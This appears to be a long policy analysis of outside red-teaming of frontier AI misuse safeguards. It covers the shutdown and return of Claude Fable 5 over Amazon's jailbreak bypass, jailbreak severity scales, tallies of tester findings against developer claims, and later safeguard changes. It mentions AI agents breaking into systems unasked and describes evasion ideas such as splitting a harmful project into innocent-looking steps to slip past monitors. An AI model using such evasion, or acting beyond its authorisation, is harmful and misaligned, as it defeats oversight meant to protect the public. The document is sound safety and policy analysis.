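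If that is right, an attacker would have had no reason to use Fable 5. Other security professionals found the argument plausible. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that about 100 of them signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Anthropic's Mythos-class models were very good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that several other models could do similar reviews. The signatories' expertise gives the letter some weight, but Moussouris acknowledges that her colleagues hadn't read Amazon's report, so they could vouch for what other models can do in general but not for how those models would have done on Amazon's examples.

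The examples in Anthropic's comparison were probably too easy. If a small model can solve every problem in a test, the test can't show how much better a large one is. Fable 5's underlying model can find difficult vulnerabilities that weaker models miss, and officials needed to know whether the same technique would have got Fable 5 to find those too. Anthropic says that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but this describes only Amazon's tests, and the technique might have exposed such capabilities on harder code.

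Someone could have checked this fairly easily by using the technique on Fable 5 to look for vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and Opus 4.8 doesn't. Anthropic would be right if Fable 5 found few of them, but if it found most of them, the bypass unlocked something valuable, even though the examples in Amazon's report were trivial. Anthropic may have run such a test during its two weeks of work with the government, but it doesn't mention one in its announcement. Amazon's researchers had also tried their requests on Mythos and an Opus model, so their report may contain part of the answer. Moussouris's post doesn't include a comparison of the three models' results.

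Officials based their reasoning on the model's underlying capability rather than on the examples. One told Axios that the administration didn't regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit often critical of AI companies, argues similarly that Fable 5 could be dangerous if people can easily get past these safeguards, since Anthropic had itself judged the version without them too dangerous for general release.

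That argument is sound, but a narrow bypass doesn't show that its condition is met. Getting a model to repair faulty code falls far short of getting it to break into a network. The published evidence favors Anthropic in this dispute, mainly because nobody has shown the technique producing anything that a weaker model couldn't. Anthropic's case would be much stronger if someone outside the company tested the technique on hard vulnerabilities.

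### Would the same standard halt every release?

On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow jailbreak, it would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The premise that every model can be jailbroken is well supported, since UK AISI has broken every system it has tested. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt.

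It is less clear that the government was applying the standard that Anthropic attacked. Officials and their associates described at least three different ones:

- Sacks said that Anthropic had to fix this particular jailbreak or withdraw the model until it did.
- Press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan said that officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass.
- A source quoted by Axios, in a passage reproduced by Willison, said that it might come down to an "attitude fix" by Anthropic.

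A demand for guardrails that nobody can bypass would stop every release. Sacks's version would still allow releases, since Anthropic patched the bypass and got its model back, but it could be very disruptive. The controls lasted 18 days. If each of 0DIN's 11 jailbreaks had led to a separate shutdown of that length, the model would have been unavailable for 198 days. Developers would also have a strong reason to avoid learning about jailbreaks, and anyone who wanted to hurt a competitor would know to look for jailbreaks in its models.

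The government doesn't seem to have applied either version consistently. CNA reports that OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. OpenAI then released it in July even though UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks, which appear more serious than Amazon's findings. Before launch, OpenAI had fixed the jailbreaks it knew about, which fits Sacks's standard, but it had not built guardrails that nobody could bypass.

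Anthropic's argument is therefore right about the rule it describes, and the industry kept releasing models because nobody enforced that rule. A company could reasonably complain that it had no way to know in advance what would get its model withdrawn. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. This order came with no specific explanation and, by Anthropic's account, a 90-minute deadline. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Congress had not written the underlying powers with publicly available AI services in mind.

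### The new classifier and CAISI's verdict

Anthropic had argued that there was little to fix, but it trained a new classifier anyway. It says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. Anthropic gives no figure for the variations on that technique that an attacker would try next.

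Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it didn't say how much more often. Harmless coding requests vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a small increase in the error rate can affect many ordinary programmers. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris objects that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. She argues that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5, so the ones most in need of help will get a weaker model.

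Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could identify the same vulnerabilities. If that is correct, then for the examples in Amazon's report, the new classifier mostly changes which Claude model finds the vulnerabilities. It reduces risk only if someone could have used the technique to find flaws that Opus 4.8 would miss, and Anthropic never conceded that. The classifier may have been a sensible precaution, or Anthropic may have needed it to get the model back on sale.

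CAISI examined the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong", referring to both versions. Some later reports don't match Anthropic's statement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* applies the praise only to the new safeguards, and Resilient Cyber says that CAISI verified the 99% figure, though Anthropic doesn't claim that it did.

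The difference matters because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which had issued the order. If CAISI's experts thought the original safeguards were extraordinarily strong, their opinion supports Anthropic's claim at launch and makes the shutdown harder to justify. But the public has only Anthropic's one-sentence paraphrase of that opinion, with no description of the tests, the hours spent on them or the failures. The Center for AI Safety mentions reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations, which may explain why CAISI didn't release its own account. Lutnick's statement shows that the government approved the model's return, but not what CAISI thought of the original safeguards, which his department had found inadequate.

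### Rating the Amazon finding

During the dispute, the two sides had no common way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic drafted a severity scale to try to provide one, and intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports that a public prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates 4, the top of the scale, and a textbook example of a database attack rates 0, the bottom.

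Anthropic hasn't published a rating for the Amazon finding, but its four criteria allow a rough estimate. Capability gain, meaning what the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, scores zero on Anthropic's evidence, because weaker models can do everything that Fable 5 did. Breadth would score somewhat higher, since the technique worked on several vulnerabilities but didn't enable hacking in general. The simple prompting raises the score for ease of weaponization, while the manual steps afterwards lower it. Discoverability is probably at or near the maximum, because Anthropic gives the maximum score to anything so easy to find that it is effectively public.

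A finding like this would normally get a moderate total, but a zero for capability gain overrides the other scores, so the Amazon finding rates 0 however easy it is to find and use. If officials were right that the technique gave access to Mythos-level skills, capability gain might be 4 and the overall rating would probably be near the top of the scale. The whole dispute is therefore about the capability gain score, which depends on Anthropic's own comparison with weaker models.

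The rule is reasonable in principle, since a jailbreak that helps nobody isn't dangerous. In practice, it lets a developer dismiss a finding by showing that other models can handle the reporter's examples. Reporters usually choose simple examples, partly because it would be irresponsible to go looking for new vulnerabilities in important software. The rule would be better if it were based on what the jailbreak could unlock, not just what the reporter unlocked with it. The draft does let assessors raise a rating when the formula understates the danger, but it doesn't let them lower one.

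While Fable 5 was still unavailable, the Washington think tank CNAS published a rival proposal, *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026). It also has four criteria: how widely a jailbreak works, whether it works in single answers or long autonomous tasks, how dangerous the unlocked content is, and how many people could obtain it. No single criterion cancels the others. The bigger difference is that CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to do the rating. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on models across the industry and then choose a proportionate response. Under this process, the government would have made its own comparison with weaker models before acting on the Amazon finding.

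The newsletter Resilient Cyber cautiously welcomes Anthropic's draft and compares it with CVSS, the standard score for software vulnerabilities. Companies and regulators used CVSS for years to decide what to repair first, but it did that job badly because it leaves out whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and what the affected system does. The draft has a similar gap, because it would give the same score to a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and the same jailbreak of an agent with access to critical systems.

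The newsletter also objects to developers owning a standard for judging their own products, and would prefer that an independent body own it, such as OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used security guidance. Its author is a founding member of OWASP's competing project, so the suggestion isn't neutral, but the objection is a good one. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft Anthropic's scale, and Google has a stake in how its own models are judged.

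Anthropic called the scale an early draft and asked for criticism. It doesn't appear to have published a revision by early December, although its September system card seems to use the scale's terms.

### Universal jailbreaks and later changes to the safeguards

Nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a universal jailbreak of Fable 5's cyber safeguards, and Anthropic said on June 30 that it knew of none. Pliny's claim in the first days doesn't change this because, according to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from another model and the rest contained only public information.

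UK AISI came closest to a universal jailbreak. According to Anthropic's system card, the institute spent about two more days extending its jailbreak for single questions to longer tasks in which the model uses software tools, and sometimes got the model to carry out several malicious steps. The institute couldn't reliably complete a whole task, but it was working on changes that might succeed. It hasn't published the outcome, which may be part of why no universal jailbreak has been confirmed.

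Whether anyone had found a universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. In its launch post, Anthropic defined one as a jailbreak that lets people use the model as if its safeguards weren't there, and said that outside red teams had found none "on long-form agentic tasks so far". Three days later, in its statement on the shutdown, it said without that qualifier that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI's looser definition requires only written answers in one domain, so UK AISI's jailbreak for single questions might have met it, depending on how many questions it worked on.

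Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August. At launch it had blocked almost all biology questions because it could no longer rule out that Mythos-class models could help experts develop new weapons. It based this concern partly on an exercise on protecting rice from an engineered disease. Two of the three teams of general biologists using Mythos 5 did better than all three teams that included plant-disease specialists. Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can make up for scarce expertise, and Anthropic fears it could do the same in weapons work.

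The block caught many harmless requests, including a question about flatulence in bees. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted outside experts and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the change cut the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%. Most questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork now get through. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use research, but it gives no detection rate, so outsiders can't tell whether the change reduced safety.

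Fable 5.1 was released in September, less than three months after the government forced Fable 5 off the market over a technique that found flaws in code. The new model kept the same biology safeguards, but according to Anthropic's system card, anyone may now use it to discover vulnerabilities in source code, even though the company calls it and Mythos 5.1 its strongest models yet for cyber work. The classifiers still block exploit development. Anthropic reports 60% fewer false alarms in cybersecurity, partly because vulnerability discovery is now allowed.

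## How often outside findings contradicted developers' claims

Between May 2025 and early December 2026, no outsider published a finding that clearly contradicted a developer's adequacy claim for a major release, but most of these claims are worded so that hardly anything could contradict them. Outsiders published tests of the safeguards on ten of the releases with such claims, and for six of them, at least one finding makes the claim harder to believe.

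### Which releases outsiders tested

The table lists 15 main releases with an adequacy claim. Some of the claims refer back to safeguards for earlier releases. OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety measures for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5, and OpenAI said it reused the July safeguards for the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna. The claim for GPT-5.3 Codex is implied, because in February 2026 it became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI's framework doesn't allow it to deploy such a model without sufficient safeguards. GPT-5.6 counts once, although it had a limited preview before the full launch.

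"Not established" leaves open whether a test took place. It doesn't mean that nobody published one.

| Release | Adequacy claim | Outside safeguard tests before launch | Outside safeguard tests after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | New | Not established | FAR.AI, Pliny |
| ChatGPT Agent (July 2025) | New | UK AISI | Not established |
| Grok 4 (July 2025) | New, made in August | Not established | AI Lab Watch, Stanford benchmark |
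| GPT-5 (August 2025) | New | UK AISI, FAR.AI | NBC News and others |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August 2025) | New | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | Carried over | Not established | Ma and colleagues |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026) | Implied | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | New | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | New | UK AISI, private testers | Amazon, FAR.AI and others |
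| GPT-5.6 (July 2026) | New | UK AISI, four private teams | FAR.AI, SecureBio (published in September) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, new versions (August 2026) | Carried over | Not established | Not established |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | New | SecureBio, four private teams | Not established |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna (September 2026) | Carried over | Not established | Not established |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | New | Not established | *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* |
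| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (November 2026) | New | Not established | Not established |

Only six of the 15 releases have a known outside test from before launch, when a bad result could still have delayed the release. Five of those six are OpenAI's. The timing is slightly unclear even for these, because OpenAI describes UK AISI's 2025 biology work as a continuing collaboration that wasn't tied to any one launch. This makes it hard to separate the institute's findings on ChatGPT Agent from those on GPT-5.

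When OpenAI applies an earlier claim to a new model, the earlier evidence applies too, including the unfavourable findings. The August versions of GPT-5.6 have the safeguards that UK AISI broke in every round of testing and expected to break again. OpenAI's repairs presumably carried over too, but no published outside test shows how well they work with the new models.

The gap in the evidence on GPT-6.2 Astra is more important. According to Zvi, OpenAI applied its "strongest safeguards yet" to the model, and the system card includes work by UK AISI, SecureBio and the private testers Irregular and Sequitur Research. The results Zvi describes from these four concern what the model can do, not how well the safeguards work.

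The list is also weighted toward OpenAI, which has ten of the 15 releases. Anthropic has three, and Google DeepMind and xAI have one each. Outsiders tested several other models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, but it is unclear what the developers claimed about those models' safeguards. It is also unclear whether Meta claimed that its safeguards were adequate for any release in this period.

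Leaving out models whose developers made no relevant claim makes a big difference to the count and favors the companies that claim the least. All of the universal jailbreaks that FAR.AI found in its July comparison of four flagship models were in Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. Its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), calls the weaknesses "preventable with engineering that exists today". If Google or SpaceXAI had claimed that universal jailbreaks of these models were hard to find, FAR.AI's average costs of $278 and $58 would be the clearest contradictions on record.

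### Sorting the findings

A finding contradicts a developer's claim if the claim as worded and the finding as reported couldn't both be true. If both could be true, the finding supports the claim when it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and weakens the claim when it is less likely.

A finding doesn't count for or against a developer's claim if it concerns requests outside the claim's scope, if the tester had switched the safeguards off, or if the public has too few details to judge. The last condition has to apply to favorable and unfavorable findings alike, so it covers both Pliny's announcements and CAISI's praise for Fable 5, which the public knows only from Anthropic's one-sentence paraphrase.

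Each entry below is one finding about one release, except for two UK AISI entries that each cover a pair of OpenAI releases. Testers listed as a group count as one entry.

| Effect on the claim | Number | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 0 | None |
| Weakens it | 9 | FAR.AI on Opus 4 (biology) and on GPT-5; NBC News on GPT-5 and its smaller version; AI Lab Watch and the Stanford benchmark on Grok 4; UK AISI on GPT-5.5 and on GPT-5.6; SecureBio on GPT-5.6; Amazon on Fable 5 |
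| Supports it | 10 | UK AISI on OpenAI's 2025 biology safeguards and on Fable 5; FAR.AI on GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Fable 5; commissioned private testers on Fable 5; *A Red-Team Study* on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1; SecureBio and the four private teams on GPT-6 Astra |
| Does not bear on it | 11 | Pliny on Opus 4 and on Fable 5; FAR.AI on Opus 4 (chemistry); three groups on GPT-5; CAISI on ChatGPT Agent and on Fable 5; Ma and colleagues on GPT-5.2; 0DIN on Fable 5; the four private teams on GPT-5.6; UK AISI on GPT-6 Astra's behaviour and on the two Astra models' hacking skills |

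Three security companies reported findings about GPT-5 that sound alarming, but none concerned biological weapons, the subject of OpenAI's adequacy claim. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that NeuralTrust and Tenable got the model to give instructions for a Molotov cocktail within a day of its launch. The third company, SPLX, ran more than 1,000 attack scenarios and gave GPT-5 a security score of 2.4% when it had no safety instructions from the business using it, and 43.4% with basic ones. These results are useful to companies building products on GPT-5.

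Some of the other placements are debatable:

- UK AISI's result for GPT-5.6 comes closest to a contradiction, because OpenAI aimed to make attackers spend "considerable time and effort" and the institute often needed only hours. It is under "weakens" because the testers had inside access that attackers lack.
- xAI reported that Grok 4 answered 0% of harmful requests, yet the model answered direct questions about sarin. Both can be true if xAI's test set contained no such questions.
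- SecureBio's result for Astra supports OpenAI's claim that the model handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol. But it weakens the claim that the safeguards are sufficient, since 17.1% of the requests that SecureBio wanted refused still got a substantive answer.

According to OpenAI, SecureBio's test counts "soft" refusals as well as outright ones. A refusal is soft when a panel of AI models judges that the answer doesn't really address the request. That last figure therefore isn't explained by the model avoiding requests without openly refusing them.

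The Amazon finding on Fable 5 is listed under "weakens" because of a single output that demonstrated an exploit. The officials who forced the model off the market would presumably call it a contradiction. Counting both this finding and UK AISI's GPT-5.6 result as contradictions would still give only two in 30 findings.

Counting releases is more informative than comparing nine findings with ten, because some sources produced several findings. FAR.AI's single set of attacks accounts for three of the supporting findings, and *A Red-Team Study* accounts for two more. Opus 4, Grok 4, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 each have at least one finding that weakens the developer's claim. ChatGPT Agent, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 have only findings that support the claim or don't bear on it. The one published test of GPT-5.2 covered too broad a mix of topics to show much about biological weapons.

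All ten supporting findings concern OpenAI or Anthropic. The only findings on xAI's one listed release weaken its claim, and no findings support or weaken Google DeepMind's.

### How the answer changes with the claim

AISI has broken every system it tested, but this contradicts almost no developer's claims, because developers rarely claim that no jailbreak exists. OpenAI and Anthropic openly expect some.

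Comparing the same findings with bolder claims gives quite different results. This table compares them with five claims a developer might make, whether or not any developer has used these words.

| Claim | Tested releases with a finding that contradicts it |
|---|---|
| No universal jailbreak existed at any stage of testing | At least 5 of 10: Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |
| No universal jailbreak existed in the version the public could use | At least 1 of 10: Opus 4 |
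| An expert with inside access needs more than a working day to find one | At least 2 of 10: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 |
| The safeguards together reduce the risk enough | 0 of 10 |
| The remaining risk is no greater than that of rival models | 0 of 10 |

Developers could be called wrong half the time or never, depending on which claim one means. People who argue about jailbreaks on social media often seem to be testing the claim in the first row, while the developers are defending the one in the fourth.

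The count drops from five releases to one because of repairs. For four of the five, the best evidence comes from tests that began before launch, and OpenAI says it fixed the problems testers reported. In the fifth case, FAR.AI attacked Opus 4's biology filters when the model was already on sale. The true number in the second row is probably higher than one, since UK AISI couldn't confirm the repair for GPT-5.5 and expected to find more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. But that expectation doesn't count as a finding, and nobody has published a demonstration.

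The last two rows show zeros for different reasons. Nobody can contradict the fourth claim because "enough" is undefined. Outsiders could test the fifth claim, but the only public dispute about it was over Amazon's finding, and the only published comparison in that dispute came from Anthropic.

Comparative claims are also harder to contradict than they seem. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards to GPT-6.2 Astra but also reported that the model had become worse at resisting jailbreaks. These statements are compatible because the model's own refusals are only one layer of the safeguards. Only an outside test of the whole system would show whether the stronger outer layers made up for the model's weaker resistance.

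### Which way the public record is biased

Safeguard failures attract attention, which pushes up the number of unfavourable findings. Suppose ten groups each spend a day attacking a new model, and each has a 10% chance of getting something worth announcing. There is a 65% chance that at least one will announce a jailbreak, and the groups that failed will probably say nothing. This bias matters less for FAR.AI's leaderboard, which was designed to rank all four models and reported the zeros too.

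Most of the other biases lower the number. Developers choose the testers they hire, set the terms, and usually write the summary. The four private teams that tested GPT-5.6 are in the last group only because OpenAI disclosed so little about what they found. A list of their findings would move that entry to another row, but developers have more reason to publish flattering findings. iAfrica reports that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests. Gray Swan says it funds the public evaluations in its new tracker and controls the findings, which avoids this problem for that project, though it also works for developers.

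The developers that seem to have weaker safeguards also have less outside testing on the public record. Google DeepMind and xAI account for two of the 15 releases, and neither has a known outside test from before launch. When FAR.AI ran the same attacks on all four companies' models, Google DeepMind's and xAI's did far worse than the others. If outsiders had tested every developer's releases as often as they tested OpenAI's, the share of unfavourable findings would probably be higher. An industry-wide figure based on this record is therefore probably too low, and it may make OpenAI look worse than its rivals because OpenAI discloses more.

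Unpublished results probably have the same effect. UK AISI's red team has listed 14 posts on AISI's blog since February 2025, and no title or summary gives a result for a named model's misuse safeguards. Such results can appear under other titles, though. The institute reported the GPT-5.5 jailbreak alongside its study of that model's hacking skills, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Other results don't name a model. The institute's biosecurity work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 found "dozens of vulnerabilities", by AISI's count, including new ways to build universal jailbreaks, but it didn't say how many belonged to which company. The table also has no entry for the automated technique AISI announced in February 2026, which produces universal jailbreaks against what it calls "the best defended systems".

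If UK AISI named the systems it broke, most, but not all, would go in the "weakens" row. A jailbreak that took a skilled team three weeks would support a claim that jailbreaks are hard to find, and at least one of the unnamed systems took more than seven hours to break. Undisclosed bounty results could also support developers' claims, for example if nobody won OpenAI's prize for breaking GPT-5.5.

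Comparisons favour the newest models because outsiders have had less time to test them. Outsiders have had 18 months to attack Opus 4 but only a few weeks to attack GPT-6.2 Astra, so the lack of findings against Astra is still very weak evidence that its safeguards are adequate.

Together, these biases probably make the count of weakened claims too low, at least for the industry as a whole. They don't explain the zero in the top row, because "sufficient" would still be undefined even if every undisclosed jailbreak were published.

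### Other counts

The best-known figure comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, a review with a much wider scope that is backed by about 30 countries. In its November update, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten tries. This is consistent with finding zero contradictions, because the update counts attacks and the table above counts claims. A successful attack doesn't contradict a developer that never promised to stop every attack.

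The 50% figure also depends heavily on allowing ten tries. If each try had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be about 6.7%. Someone could accurately summarise the same data as "attackers succeed half the time" or "93% of tries fail". The per-try figure is only a rough guide, because attackers learn from failures and some exploits work every time, so real tries aren't independent.

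Its data come from developers' reports on prompt injection, which includes attacks on a model's user as well as attempts to misuse the model. A system that is easy to trick into leaking its user's email may still be good at refusing to help with a pathogen, so the half-the-time figure can't be used to estimate how often biological or cyber safeguards fail.

Bengio and colleagues conclude in the update that important gaps remain in the evidence on how well safeguards work in the real world, partly because rapid development and release make it difficult to evaluate them under realistic conditions. The table above is fairly consistent with this conclusion, since five of the 15 releases have no established outside safeguard test.

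The two also differ on which developers to count. The update names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as developers that strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because of biological risk. AI Lab Watch also included xAI. Without xAI's Grok 4, the list would have 14 releases, and the number of findings that weaken a claim would fall from nine to seven.

No review appears to match each outside finding with the exact claim the developer made about that release. UK AISI is probably best placed to produce one, since it knows which systems it tested, how long each one resisted attack and what the developer said afterwards.

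## What developers and governments changed in response

Outside testers have prompted many individual fixes, but only a few lasting changes can be traced to their work. Most of the bigger changes, including the delayed releases and the new rules, happened because developers judged their own safeguards too weak, governments worried about what the models could do, or AI agents broke into computer systems without being asked to.

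In the table, "stated" means the developer gave outside testing as a reason for the change. "Suggested" means the change fits the testing in timing and subject, but nobody has confirmed the link.

| Change | Link to outside testing of misuse safeguards |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's biology safeguards, and later ones that drew on them (from 2025) | Stated: UK AISI and other red teams |
| Anthropic's extra cyber classifier and draft severity scale for Claude Fable 5 (mid-2026) | Stated: Amazon's bypass |
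| Stronger refusals in GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Suggested |
| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 (before July 9, 2026) | None found: the government asked for it |
| Staged access to GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills (September 2026) | None found: OpenAI cites the model's capability |
| Anthropic's pause on general release (announced November 2026) | None found: Anthropic cites its own standard |
| White House accord (September 2026) | None found |
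| EU and California rules (2024 to 2025) | None found: they predate most of the findings |

### What OpenAI changed between GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI's jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 bypassed every layer of safeguards. OpenAI had worked mainly on the classifiers for that model, and it says that for Astra it invested further in the model's own refusals. Its best-known evidence is the rise from 59% to 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests, though the gains in biology were much larger.

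| Test | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber jailbreak prompts refused | OpenAI | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| High-risk biology jailbreak prompts refused | OpenAI | 5.8% | 97.3% |
| Severe biology requests handled safely | OpenAI | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| Harmless biology questions not refused | OpenAI | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| Biology requests refused, of those SecureBio wanted refused | SecureBio | 66.2% | 82.9% |

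The model's failure rate on severe biology requests fell from about one in 18 to one in 500, but the share of harmless questions it wrongly refused rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

The 5.8% makes GPT-5.6 Sol look worse than it was, because these prompts, like the cyber ones, were designed to break OpenAI's earlier models.

An independent test by SecureBio, run with the safeguards on, partly confirmed the biology gain. It found an improvement of about 17 points rather than 90.

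Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have confirmed that Astra's cyber safeguards are better than GPT-5.6's. Four private teams found no qualifying jailbreak of Astra, but OpenAI had tightened its definition of a qualifying jailbreak since GPT-5.6, so their result doesn't measure how much changed between the two models. The AI security company Irregular also tested Astra before launch, but OpenAI describes that work as a test of the model's hacking skills.

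OpenAI also gave Astra a second, stricter refusal boundary, which may matter more than the percentages. When OpenAI switches it on for accounts it considers risky, the model refuses most requests that could serve either attack or defence. OpenAI's monitors now use more context for these accounts, because an attacker can split a harmful project into steps that each look acceptable.

Under the usual arrangement, someone can set off dozens of warnings and still use the same model until OpenAI bans the account. The new system addresses this weakness, since failed attempts could make later ones harder. No published outside test shows whether it works. A fair test would need ordinary accounts that OpenAI is free to restrict.

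The slower monitor, which reads flagged conversations and decides what to block, seems to have improved less. OpenAI says it performs about as well as it did for GPT-5.5, the model whose safeguards UK AISI broke in six hours. OpenAI had added other classifiers since then, so the system as a whole may still have improved.

### Did the outside findings cause these changes?

OpenAI doesn't credit UK AISI with the improvements in Astra. It says that it drew lessons from the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and that a model at the Critical level of hacking skill needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI also trained Astra against its own automated attackers.

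UK AISI's findings probably helped. The institute had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round of testing only two months earlier, and OpenAI checked Astra against jailbreaks from previous testing periods. But the timing doesn't fit a quick response very well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports the same safeguards as in July and about the same resistance to jailbreaks as recent predecessors. Resistance improved only with the next generation of models, which OpenAI might have trained to refuse more anyway.

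The link between outside testing and developers' changes is much clearer for 2025. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards for agents incorporated lessons from its earlier work on biological misuse, including red-teaming by UK AISI and others, although it doesn't say which lessons.

Google and SpaceXAI had more to fix after FAR.AI's comparison in July 2026, but neither appears to have announced a lasting change to its misuse safeguards since. Later Grok models have done better on some other tests, and SpaceXAI doesn't appear to have explained why.

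### Delayed and staged releases

OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview because the US government asked it to. The four private red teams worked for much of the period before the full launch, so the delay may have given OpenAI more time to fix problems. No public account links the request to anything those teams or UK AISI found.

OpenAI staged access to its Astra model on its own initiative. It delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. At launch, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced security work. OpenAI planned to extend this access to others through Daybreak Blue, a tier of its trusted access programme for people who defend computer systems.

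OpenAI reports that on one set of tasks, which involved writing code to prove that a software flaw is exploitable, Astra completed 2.4% under the standard safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 5% under the standard safeguards, so the public version became stricter as the underlying model became more capable. Because the gap between the tiers is so large, a stolen or fraudulently obtained Daybreak account could be more useful to an attacker than most jailbreaks. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among its threats and requires individual members to turn on extra account security.

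Anthropic went further in November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the company's chief executive, argues that a model's potential for misuse depends on its safeguards and on how the developer tests them. He also discloses that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, because "they were not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026).

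Developers rarely say publicly that their misuse safeguards aren't good enough. The statement also goes beyond Anthropic's published plan to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first generation it deployed. Anthropic now seems to accept that the standard should rise as its models become more capable.

Amodei presents this as Anthropic's own finding and doesn't mention a jailbreak or an outside tester in that passage. Anthropic had let several outside evaluators work inside the company by then, so they may have contributed, but there is no direct evidence that they did.

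Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. Many headlines were about this delay, which is separate from the release pause. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the delay is meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident prompted it. The release pause has no published end date because it depends on the classifiers.

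*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software blog Tech Trenches, objects that outsiders can't check the training delay because Anthropic is the only source for both the original and new dates. But it notes that Anthropic had already told investors in October, before its stock market listing, about a delay of more than a month. The blog believes there was some real delay because a false statement to investors would have carried legal risk.

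The release pause is also hard to check, because Anthropic hasn't published the standard, so outsiders can't tell whether the next release meets it. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the essay, and Eadicicco notes that it kept releasing models in the preceding months. The pause may have started after November 9, or it may cover only models more capable than those two. The earlier releases don't show that the pause is meaningless, because classifiers could be good enough for Fable 5.2 and too weak for its successor.

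### Who can require an outside test

Of the four sets of rules relevant to independent assessments of a model's safeguards, only the European Union's explicitly allows a public body to test them when the developer objects.

| Rules | Must outsiders test misuse safeguards before release? | What can the authorities do? |
|---|---|---|
| US executive order, June 2026 | No. Companies may give the government early access | Ask for access |
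| White House accord, September 2026 | No. Companies promise to hire an auditor for their internal controls | Nothing specific |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Signatories of the code need outside evaluations, with exceptions | Test the model, fine the company, restrict or recall the model |
| California's SB 53 | No. Developers must disclose how far outsiders took part | Fine the company |

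The US executive order set up a voluntary framework under which the government can examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. It explicitly does not create a licensing requirement. The order came too early to be a response to the bypass of Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) discussed the order on June 10, the day before Amazon's chief executive told officials about the bypass.

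In practice the government had more power than the order suggests. It used export controls to force Fable 5 off the market, and CAISI examined the model's safeguards before officials let it return. Anthropic could hardly have refused that test, although no AI safety law required it.

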